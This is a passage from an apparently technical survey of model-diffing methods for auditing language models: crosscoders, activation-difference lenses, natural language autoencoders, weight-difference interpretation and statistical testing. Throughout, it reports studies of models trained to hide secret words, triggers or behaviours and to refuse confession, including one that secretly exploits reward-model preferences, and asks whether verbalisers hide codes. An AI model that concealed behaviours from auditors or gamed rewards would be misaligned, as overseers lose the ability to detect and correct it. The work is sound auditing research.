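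In an ordinary crosscoder, training pushes any feature that can reduce the other model's error, even slightly, to do so. A feature in $I_A$ has a direction of length zero in model B throughout training, so model B's error never affects it. The reserved space also removes some of the competition for dictionary entries described earlier.

The division did not reduce overall quality. Both kinds of crosscoder explained 81.7% of the variance in the activations of Llama and Qwen, and their features were equally easy to interpret. But the sizes of the exclusive parts are fixed in advance, so the number of exclusive features does not measure how different the models are.

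### A synthetic test and a translation test

Nobody knows which concepts two real models have in common, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first made artificial activations from 2,048 random directions, each standing for a concept. Each model had 51 directions of its own, and the two shared the other 1,946. To imitate a difference in architecture, they applied a random linear transformation and a shift to model B's directions.

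The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its lead was clearest when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real models. In most settings it also produced more false positives, which were exclusive features that represented a shared concept or no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that an auditor should accept this because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one, but that depends on how many harmless ones there are to check. The test also suited the DFC because every exclusive concept was completely absent from the other model, and differences between real models may be less clear-cut.

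They next tested whether the shared features really link corresponding directions in Llama and Qwen. They took three steering vectors that other researchers' method had derived from Llama without any crosscoder, one each for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour. To translate a vector $v^A$, they found the ten shared features whose Llama directions were closest to it and averaged the matching Qwen directions:

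$$v^B = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \cos(d_i^A, v^A)$$

The two features closest to the sycophancy vector had similarities of 0.38 and 0.26. If the average used only those two, the first would get 59% of the weight.

When steered with the translated vectors, Qwen flattered its user much as Llama did, and both models invented Nobel Prize winners. The evil vector had less similar effects, making Llama nihilistic and Qwen manipulative. The features behind the hallucination vector had labels such as formal writing, corporate language and numbered lists, so an auditor could hardly have predicted the vector's effect from those labels. The evidence is limited to sample answers for three vectors, but it suggests that the alignment holds for directions the crosscoder had no feature for.

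### The exclusivity score

Jiralerspong and Bricken test whether a feature is really exclusive to one of two real models without relying on the crosscoder. They train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, a technique called model stitching, and use it to translate the feature's direction. They steer the first model with the original direction and the second with the translated one, at strengths from 0 to 10, on open prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude Opus 4.1 rates the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating.

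For example, one feature made Llama talk increasingly about "problems" as the strength rose. The translated direction did the same to Qwen, so the feature scored 1. Another feature made Llama claim to be a floating island resort, but its translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", so it scored 5.

The researchers scored 500 randomly chosen features from each part of the DFC, and the 500 for each model that an ordinary crosscoder ranked as most exclusive. They dropped features that were inactive, were hard to interpret or had no clear steering effect. The DFC's exclusive features mostly scored 5, while the ordinary crosscoder's included both high scores and many 1s. The shared features scored nearly the same in both. The ordinary crosscoder's 500 most Llama-specific features had an average relative norm of only 0.89, so they all had some direction in Qwen.

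A score of 5 is weak evidence about any single feature. Qwen can presumably represent a floating island, and its repetitive answer may only mean that the map translated the direction badly. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) trained such maps only between models of the same family with the same tokenizer. Mapping between unrelated models is harder, and a bad map would make shared features look exclusive. The comparison between the two kinds of crosscoder is more reliable because both used the same map.

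Features with a perfect score included those for descriptions of hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and those for leap-year calculations and dowry customs in Qwen. Both models probably contain information about all four topics.

### Llama against Qwen, and GPT-OSS against DeepSeek

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The training data for each pair was 100 million aligned activations, half from web pages and half from chats. Claude Opus 4.1 then explained each feature and flagged those that might concern harmful content or behaviour.

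| Model | Exclusive features | Active | Active and interpretable | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | about 6,550 | 5,178 | 4,133 | 351 |
| Qwen | about 6,550 | 5,929 | 5,129 | 251 |
| GPT-OSS | about 6,550 | 6,532 | 5,455 | 276 |
| DeepSeek | about 6,550 | 6,505 | 5,376 | 185 |

The flagging prompt listed kinds of harm to look for, such as censorship, deception and medical misinformation, with a final item for anything else of concern. The crosscoder needs no such list, but the flagging step, like a benchmark, depends partly on risks that somebody has already thought of.

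The researchers picked the flagged features that had clear effects. They tested each main feature at a range of strengths on 30 prompts written for it. Claude Opus 4.1 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour and how coherent the answer was.

Amplifying Qwen's Chinese Communist Party alignment feature raised the ratings for agreement with Chinese government positions, and suppressing it lowered them. The same steering had almost no effect on Llama. When asked about controversial topics in other countries, the steered Qwen began talking about the Communist Party, so this isn't a general propaganda feature. Claude had labelled it as text about human rights issues, dissent and persecution in China, but only steering showed which side the model takes on those subjects.

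Qwen also had narrower features for Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese lending to developing countries. Amplifying the Hong Kong feature made Qwen answer "What's on your mind?" by declaring its loyalty to the principle of "one country, two systems".

Amplifying Llama's American exceptionalism feature raised the ratings for belief in American superiority but had no effect on Qwen. With the feature strongly amplified, Llama described the United States when asked to describe Italy. The feature is therefore specific to the United States and not about national pride in general.

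The researchers suppressed a copyright-refusal feature in GPT-OSS on 30 requests for well-known works, such as the opening of a Harry Potter novel, and the model stopped refusing. When they amplified the feature on 30 harmless questions, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Steering in both directions had the predicted effect, which makes this one of the best-supported findings. Another feature made GPT-OSS introduce itself as ChatGPT.

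The copyright feature is also the best evidence that the method can find something unexpected. The researchers looked for the political features because earlier work had reported that a DeepSeek model refused politically sensitive questions, but they didn't know about the copyright difference beforehand. They also found a Chinese Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model, which Anthropic presents as confirmation that the method is consistent. DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, as its name indicates, so the finding is less independent than one in an unrelated Chinese model would be.

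### Representations and concepts

According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, most of the exclusive features don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Even the flagged features mostly concern ordinary safety subjects. Sexual content and violence account for two thirds of Llama's 351, and both models have "exclusive" features for hacking instructions, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. When the researchers tried prompts that should trigger these features, Llama and Qwen refused in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect the models produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms.

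"Exclusive" refers to a model's representation of a concept, not to the concept itself. A feature for Communist Party alignment in Qwen's part of the dictionary shows at most that Qwen has a direction for the party's positions with no linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may still encode information about those positions in another form. A reviewer needs separate evidence, from steering and from ordinary prompts, that the models behave differently.

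The results also vary between training runs. The researchers trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen, three of them with the same settings and different random seeds, and one ordinary crosscoder:

| Feature | Ordinary crosscoder | DFC, 1% exclusive | DFC, 3% exclusive | DFC, 5% exclusive (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 |
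| Chinese lending | No | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | No | No | No | 1 of 3 |

An American exceptionalism feature appeared in four of the five DFCs, but the five differed in partition size as well as seed. The ordinary crosscoder's only Qwen feature in the table ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so a reviewer who read only the top thousand would miss it.

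If one run has a two-in-three chance of finding a feature, three runs would find it at least once about 96% of the time. Collecting the activations took a day on three graphics processors, and each run then took about a day on one. Labelling was probably the larger burden, at roughly 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per experiment. When Anthropic published these results in March 2026, it had not applied the method to a frontier model.

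### Why it did worse on a model and its own fine-tuned version

In early experiments on base models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", similar features that appear in both exclusive parts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen the same with their crosscoders. Jiralerspong and Bricken leave the cause to future work, but the fixed size of the exclusive parts is a likely cause. Each part has about 6,550 entries, even if fine-tuning changed only a few dozen concepts. Training can fill the spare entries with shared concepts that didn't fit in the shared part, because storing such a concept twice, once for each model, still lowers the error. The duplicated safety features in Llama and Qwen may have the same cause, but unrelated models have more real differences to fill the space.

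The changes are also smaller, and crosscoders have trouble with small changes. Kassem and colleagues claim only that DFCs isolate the large, stable differences between independently trained models.

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) used DFCs to study a less subtle change, comparing Qwen2.5-3B with a version that had learned to call software tools through reinforcement learning. Amplifying a single feature from the trained model's exclusive part raised the share of prompts on which it named the right tool by 65 percentage points. An ordinary crosscoder raised it by 70 points, but this required amplifying 33 features together. With 40 prompts per test, the two results are indistinguishable, so the partition made the behaviour easier to locate and control but did not produce a stronger effect.

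The exclusive part didn't contain everything that training had added, either. Replacing the base model's activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions raised that model's average rate of naming the right tool from zero to 6.8%, which suggests that shared features carried part of the new ability. But the same replacement in the trained model raised its rate from 19% to 50%. A faithful reconstruction should leave a model's behaviour about the same, so this change makes the 6.8% hard to interpret.

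### Mixture-of-experts and dense models

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a small model of each kind, both using the same number of weights per token, on the same billion tokens of code, scientific papers and children's-style stories. They then trained a crosscoder on the third of the models' five layers.

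An ordinary crosscoder classed many features as shared between a mixture-of-experts model and a dense one, although the features' directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that it overstated how much the models share. They switched to a BatchTopK crosscoder with designated shared features, which explained about 87% of the variance. Its dictionary had 18,940 shared features, 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model and 3,226 exclusive to the dense model. The features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model were active more often than the shared ones, and those exclusive to the dense model were active less often.

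The cosine evidence is weaker than it looks because we have no reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same direction for the same concept. In the earlier two-unit network, swapping the units would turn the direction (1, 0) into (0, 1). The two directions have a cosine similarity of zero but the same meaning. The ordinary crosscoder may therefore have correctly identified some of those features as shared, and forcing designated features to point the same way in both models could distort the counts.

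The counts also depend on the chosen cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7, because the relative norms were spread continuously instead of falling into three distinct groups as they did for Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Chaudhari and colleagues didn't examine what any of the features represent. They also didn't compare two dense models that differed only in their random seed, which would have shown how many exclusive features arise without any difference in architecture.

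### One dictionary for many models

Other researchers have since tried to make a single dictionary fit many models, which would let a tester label the features once. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one on four base models with about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. They extend the text-matching procedure above to four tokenizers. The four models vote on which features are active in each stretch of text, with equal weight so that a model with large activations can't dominate. But half the time during training, one model alone determines the features, so that the dictionary also works when a tester has only that model.

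The shared dictionary explained 80% of the variance in the activations when features were selected separately for each model, compared with 83% for autoencoders trained on one model each. An ordinary crosscoder on the same four models explained 57%, largely because it reached only 23% for Gemma. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result for an autoencoder trained in a space shared by Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3, which kept 93.8% to 98.8% of the usefulness of separate autoencoders.

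Ognev and colleagues can also attach a new model by training only its encoder and decoder, leaving the dictionary and its labels unchanged. A tester could then compare how strongly two unrelated models use the same labelled feature, as OpenAI's researchers did with a model and its fine-tuned version. The published tests measure how well the dictionary fits the models, not whether it reveals known differences between them. The dictionary's training rewards features that serve every model, which is the opposite of what a DFC's training encourages. A frozen dictionary, like one trained only on a base model, also has no entry for a concept that only the new model has.

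## Putting changes in activations and weights into words

Some methods translate the difference between two models' activations or weights directly into words, without a dictionary of features.

### Averaging activation differences

The Activation Difference Lens requires no training. Minder and colleagues designed it on the premise that narrow fine-tuning pushes a model's activations in a constant direction, even on text that has nothing to do with the training. A tester applies it to a base model and its fine-tuned version as follows:

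1. Give both models 10,000 web texts and record their middle-layer activations on the first five tokens.
2. At each of the five positions, subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and average the differences over all the texts. This gives five vectors.
3. Read each vector as tokens. The logit lens applies the model's final step, which turns an activation into logits, straight to the vector. Patchscope inserts the vector while the model reads a prompt that pairs words with themselves ("word → word"), so that the next token tends to name whatever the vector stands for.
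4. Steer the fine-tuned model with each vector while it answers 20 everyday prompts, at the largest strength that leaves the answers coherent.

Averaging removes whatever depends on the particular text. If the differences on three texts are (3, 1), (−2, 1) and (−1, 1), their average is (0, 1), which leaves only the part that all three share.

Minder and colleagues steered a model that had acquired a preference for cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. It wrote about "a cozy cat coffee". A model trained on risky financial advice answered the same request with tips on high-growth stocks. Across 33 model organisms, between 20% and 80% of the top Patchscope tokens at the most informative position concerned the subject of the fine-tuning.

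To check whether these clues help someone who doesn't know the answer, the researchers gave them to an auditing agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the purpose of each fine-tuning. An LLM judge graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. A 2 usually meant the agent had named the broad subject, and higher grades required details such as the specific false facts.

| What the agent received | Prompts it could send to both models | Graded 2 or higher | Graded 4 or higher |
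|---|---|---|---|
| Results of the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Results of the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent without the lens did well only on models that play a guessing game with a secret word, because those models readily reveal that they are playing it.

### Why the signal fades

Minder and colleagues suspect that the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its training loss by favouring cake in every context. They tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along the shift with the base model's value. This made its predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents. On ordinary web text, it improved the predictions of the Qwen and Llama models. The Gemma result was unclear, because replacing almost any direction in that model disrupted it.

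If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should remove the signal. The researchers added web text to 40,000 documents about false facts. Adding 4,000 web texts weakened the signal considerably, and with 40,000 no agent averaged a grade above 2. The Llama model's signal disappeared with only 4,000, but that model had also learned the false facts less firmly. Some of the fading may therefore come from weaker learning rather than better concealment.

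Minder and colleagues found little or nothing when they applied the method to ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. An empty result on a normal update is therefore not evidence that the model changed little. A behaviour that needs a trigger would also be hard to detect, because averaging nearly erases rare changes.

Even when the lens works, someone still has to turn its tokens and odd text into a difference hypothesis, as with Diff Mining.

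### Models that read activations

A language model can learn to put activations into words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In their main example, the oracle reveals the goal and the secret word of a model playing a guessing game.

Activation oracles are typically trained on tasks with known answers: answering questions about conversations, classification, and predicting the tokens before or after an activation. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), this makes oracles hard to evaluate. An oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text, which would let it score well without revealing anything about the model's internal state.

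The question can also suggest the answer. Researchers at Anthropic trained their own oracles with a deliberately simple recipe and found that rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%. When asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need neither questions nor labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor sees only the description and has to rebuild the activation. The verbaliser's reward is the negative of the reconstruction error:

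$$r(h, z) = -\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$$

Here $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output, and all activations have length 1. Suppose $h$ is (0.6, 0.8). If the reconstructor outputs (0.8, 0.6) from one description and (0, 1) from another, the rewards are −0.08 and −0.40. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions like the first more likely, while the reconstructor learns from the same examples to reconstruct activations more accurately.

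This reward does not measure whether the text is readable English, and some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting point. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 30% to 40% before reinforcement learning. Training and using NLAs takes a lot of compute. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, and the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation.

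### Verbalising the difference between two models

An NLA is trained on the whole activations of one model, so its verbaliser might produce nonsense when given the difference between two models' activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the NLAs that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B.

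The first test used word analogies inside a single model. If man is to king as woman is to queen, then the activation for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", should lie near the one for "queen". The verbaliser described about 30,000 such combinations. For activations taken at the token of the word itself, 80% to 87% of the descriptions contained the missing fourth word, and almost none mentioned the subtracted one. Some answers could have come from association, since "Baghdad" alone may prompt "Iraq". On the analogies where the third word alone never produced the answer, the rate was still 77% to 82%. The verbaliser can therefore follow addition and subtraction of activations, at least for single words.

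An NLA made for the original model still works on some fine-tuned versions. For lightly fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma models, reconstruction was about as good as before or slightly better. For the Llama models that hide a secret word, the explained variance fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the game. The NLA was useless on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. Before reusing an NLA, Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest measuring how far the activations have moved, which takes little compute. By that standard, a major new release would probably need its own NLA.

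They then gave the verbaliser differences between each original model and 20 versions of it that hide a secret word. All the prompts were neutral, such as a request for a bedtime story, so the word could not come from the text. For most of the models, some descriptions named the word.

The best places to look were the tokens before the user's message, such as the markers and the short instruction telling the model it is a helpful assistant. The activations at these tokens don't depend on what the user writes, so a tester could read them without designing prompts or having the fine-tuned model write anything. But for a given model, a position usually revealed the word either nearly every time or almost never, and the positions that worked varied between models, so a tester would have to read several.

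Some of the hits were false. The Qwen verbaliser mentioned "book" in 40% of its readings of models with a different secret word, and it also mentioned "song" too often. It made few false mentions of the other words.

Further reinforcement learning on differences, with a bonus for naming the secret word, raised the Qwen verbaliser's success rate at naming it from 9.2% to 35.8% on seven models not used in the training. Gemma 3 12B improved only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The training also made the Qwen verbaliser start mentioning "snow", in up to 12.6% of readings of models that hid other words. The bonus suits a test in which the answer is always one common noun, but it is unclear what to reward when the change could be anything.

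NLAs did less well on emergent misalignment, where the answer is a tendency instead of a word. The three organisms in the table are versions of Qwen2.5 7B trained on different kinds of bad advice. An agent wrote a hypothesis from each method's output, without prompting the models, and a judge graded it from 1 to 5. The last column shows results for an agent that saw no activations but could send both models up to five prompts.

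| Fine-tuned on | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

Each grade is an average of five runs, with a standard deviation of up to 0.75, so the smaller gaps mean little. Still, the cheapest method had the best average. Blasi Núñez and colleagues attribute the NLAs' weak results to the style of their descriptions. These nearly always open with a label for genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure", and only some mention the subject of the fine-tuning. The agent mistook the recurring label for the main finding.

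A tester can also use an NLA on the new model's activations alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a Claude Haiku 3.5 counterpart of the Llama model that held 52 false beliefs about reward models' preferences. The Claude version secretly exploits those preferences. Auditing agents with an NLA could discover that the model knew it was doing this, even without access to its training data. Agents with a sparse autoencoder did not discover this reliably. The results depended heavily on the layer. Descriptions from an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from NLAs two thirds of the way through mentioned individual preferences but not the idea that connected them.

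### A model that describes its own weight change

Activations depend on the text the tester chooses, whereas a weight change is the same for every input. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a model to describe weight changes. They work mainly with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model uses $W + BA$. The rank is the number of columns in $B$. If $W$ is 4,000 by 4,000, a rank-1 change requires learning only 8,000 numbers, compared with the 16 million in $W$.

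Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts from the answers:

1. Choose a description $y_i$, such as "Harry Potter", and have a language model play a character who fits it.
2. Fine-tune the base model on those conversations, which gives a model $M_i$ whose change matches the description.
3. Repeat this thousands of times with different descriptions.
4. Train one further adapter, $A^*$, which makes any of these models answer a fixed question $q$, such as "What topic were you trained on?", with the right description. The training minimises

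$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_{M_i \oplus A^*}(y_i \mid q)$$

where $M_i \oplus A^*$ is the fine-tuned model with the adapter added. The adapter can then go onto a fine-tuned model that it has never met.

In their main test, Goel and colleagues used models that brought up a hidden topic only if the user's message began with a secret code, with 4,660 models for training and 100 for testing. On a scale from 1 to 5, the adapter's answers for Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76. Asking the models directly scored 1.21, and guessing from their answers to 20 questions scored 1.38. The adapter did about as well as a tester who knew the code and could put it before all 20 questions. It scored 4.66 when an invisible character replaced the code, so it had not merely learned to recognise the codes in its training.

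A separate adapter summarised what a model had learned from 100 invented news stories about one event. It scored 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma3-4B.

Neither adapter worked on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 when applied to the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the hidden topics, about the same as simply asking. A reviewer of a real update doesn't know beforehand what kind of change to train an adapter for. Goel and colleagues hope that larger and more varied training sets will help, but each example requires a fine-tuning run, and a new base model would need a new training set.

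The adapter also failed to find triggers. When Goel and colleagues retrained it to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, it got none of 100 right on any of the five models they tried. They suggest that triggers may be inherently harder to find. For example, a program can store a scrambled version of a password and print a secret when the scrambled input matches, so reading the program reveals the secret but not the password. DeepMind's agent also had more trouble with triggers than with behaviours, although it worked from text alone.

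The results are harder to interpret because the adapter modifies the same model whose change it is meant to describe, so it might interfere with that change, and because the base model isn't available for comparison. Goel and colleagues also don't know whether the adapter responds to the weights themselves or to the activations that the changed weights produce.

### Keeping the strongest part of a weight change

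Another approach edits the weight change until the model reveals itself. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* calls it SVD rank truncation, and the forum post *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* gives the details. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces of rank 1, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

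Each $u_i$ and $v_i$ is a direction of length 1, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the size of the piece. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\ 3 & -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 3 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

where the pieces have sizes $\sqrt{18}$, or 4.2, and $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.4. Rank truncation keeps the first and discards the second. The stable rank, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$, measures how much that loses. Here it is 20/18, or 1.1, which is close to 1 because one piece dominates.

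The researchers used AuditBench, for which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours and then trained it not to confess. In the model whose weights the post examines closely, most matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2. The researchers guessed that the largest piece holds the behaviour and the smaller ones hold the secrecy, so truncating to the largest piece would leave a model that behaves oddly and will talk about it.

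To test the guess, they cut every matrix in each weight change to rank 1, added the result to the base model and asked it 15 questions that invited a confession. An agent read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviours, succeeding if any was right. For instance, the truncated version of a model that flatters Anthropic's staff said that it might be too agreeable with people who claim certain jobs. With its full weight change, the model said only that it hedged too much.

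The agent succeeded on 85% to 98% of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but on only 18% to 38% of those that had learned it from sample conversations. Ordinary prompting reveals the behaviour in about 40% of the models trained on conversations.

The models' knowledge of their own behaviour may explain the gap. Before the secrecy training, models that had read documents about their behaviour confessed on 59% of prompts, compared with 10.5% for those that had only seen examples of it. Anthropic reports that the strongest secrecy training cut both rates to under 2%. If truncation only undoes the secrecy, it can't bring out a description the model never had. Ordinary updates also tend to teach by example, so this is a serious limit on the method.

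A change that mixes many behaviours is even harder to put into words. On a model with the 52 supposed preferences of reward models, rank 1 revealed none of them, and ranks 2 and 3 revealed three each. The agent didn't suspect that reward models were involved until rank 3. The researchers acknowledge that there is no theoretical reason to expect training to put separate behaviours into separate pieces, and they tested only LoRA changes. They also needed the base model, which the other AuditBench tools don't use.

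The components of a weight or activation change may be useful even if nobody can put them into words. *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* describes checking whether a model's activations line up with the top directions of its weight change, and reports that this detects the use of a hidden trigger almost perfectly.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also tested adversarial decoding, its version of logit diff amplification, which matched rank truncation on AuditBench. An auditor without the base model could still use adversarial decoding by substituting a reference model given a safety prompt.

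### Fluent descriptions and faithful ones

All the trained verbalisers write confident prose whether or not they are right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs often invented details. On a text about Korean history, one might name a king or a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. A tester can check claims about the text by reading it, but has no such check for claims about what the model represents.

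A verbaliser can get a high reconstruction score with wrong descriptions. If it wrote "zebra" for every activation connected with cake, the reconstructor would learn that "zebra" stands for cake, and the score would be excellent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the starting point and the penalty, not the reconstruction objective, keep the text in fluent English. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. However, simple linear classifiers were better than the same system at sorting those activations into categories.

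Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs) hide codes in their descriptions of activations. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructed activations got only slightly worse, so the NLAs did not depend much on exact wording. These tests could still miss a code in which "zebra" stands for cake, because the reconstructor might also turn "a striped African animal" into an activation for cake.

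Editing a description is a harder test. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the description of its activations mentioned rabbits repeatedly. The researchers changed the rabbits to mice in the text, turned both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This works only if the reconstructor's vector for "mouse" means something similar to the model. The same test should work on a description of the difference between two models, by changing "cat" to "dog" and checking what the steered model prefers.

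Researchers can also choose questions that the surrounding text doesn't answer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions reveal a writer's native language, using English essays by people with nine native languages. The researchers first ask the model itself, in 32 wordings, to confirm that it can't or won't give the answer. For a model diff, neutral prompts serve the same purpose, since a bedtime story about a robot contains no clue to the secret word.

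NLAs also discard the size of a difference, because they scale every vector to the same length before reading it. If two models differed only by rounding noise, the verbaliser would presumably still write a fluent paragraph about it. A tester should therefore run the same procedure on a pair with a known harmless difference, and on other fine-tuned versions of the same model. The comparison with other models matters because a verbaliser that mentions "book" in 40% of its readings of unrelated models can be at most 2.5 times as likely to mention it when "book" really is the secret. After the extra training, the Qwen verbaliser named the right word in 35.8% of readings and most wrong words in under 2%, so it was about 18 times as likely to name a word when that word was the secret.

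## Checking a reported difference and the tool that reported it

Every method described so far produces a difference hypothesis, and a false one can sound as plausible as a true one. A tester has to check the hypothesis before anyone acts on it. To rely on the tool, the tester also needs to know how often its hypotheses are right and how many real differences it misses.

### Testing one claim

A reported difference must be stated so that a test could show it to be false. Barez and colleagues note a growing demand in interpretability research for falsifiable and reproducible claims. In the earlier example, the claim was that the new model leaves out the main flaw in a business plan more often than the old one does when users present the plan as their own and ask for an opinion. That claim nearly meets this standard, but it needs a minimum size for the difference, such as 10 percentage points,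 because with enough answers even a half-point difference becomes statistically significant. The tester should settle the wording, the number of prompts and the method of judging before seeing any test answers.

The test needs prompts that played no part in finding the claim, like the 500 that Kempf and colleagues set aside. On the original prompts, the accident that made a pattern look striking would count a second time as evidence for it. Distinct prompts also matter more than repeated answers. If a tester draws $m$ answers to each prompt, and two answers to the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho$ on the behaviour in question, then $n$ answers are worth about

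$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 20 prompts, ten answers to each and a correlation of 0.5, 200 answers are worth about 36.

Some of the new prompts should fall just outside the stated condition, such as one about someone else's business plan. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) plant a bias in a medical model and check its condition with two sets of questions that differ only in whether the patient detail meant to trigger the bias appears. A model that gives the biased answer to both sets hasn't learned a bias about patients.

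To find the noise level, the tester compares the old model with itself. If that model leaves out the flaw in 9% of answers, two batches of 100 answers will differ by less than about 8 points in 95% of comparisons. So a gap of 8 points between the old and new models would be weak evidence of a real difference, and a gap of 25 points would be strong evidence. Both batches should go through the whole procedure, including the judge, because errors can enter at any stage. If a tool reports 12 differences between a model and itself and 30 between the old and new models, about 12 of the 30 may be false.

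Comparing a model with itself measures only the randomness of sampling. Training is random too, so repeating the same update could produce a somewhat different model. This variation doesn't matter to a reviewer judging one particular checkpoint, but it does to anyone claiming that a kind of training causes a change. For this reason, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, repeated part of their training with the data in three different orders.

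### Correcting for many claims

A tool that tests 200 claims at the 5% level will confirm about 10 of them even if all 200 are false. The share of errors among the confirmed claims can be much higher than 5%. Suppose 20 of the 200 are true and the tool confirms 16 of those. It will also confirm about 9 of the 180 false ones, so about 9 of the 25 confirmed claims, or 36%, will be wrong.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of claims, so that each needs a p-value below 0.00025. This keeps the chance of even one false claim under 5%, but it discards many true ones. A common alternative, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, limits the expected share of false claims among those accepted. The tester sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

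$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

and accepts the first $k$ claims. With 200 claims and $\alpha = 0.05$, the limits are 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075, 0.001 and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.00001, 0.0002, 0.0006 and 0.002, and no later one is under its limit, the tester accepts three claims. The simple correction would accept two.

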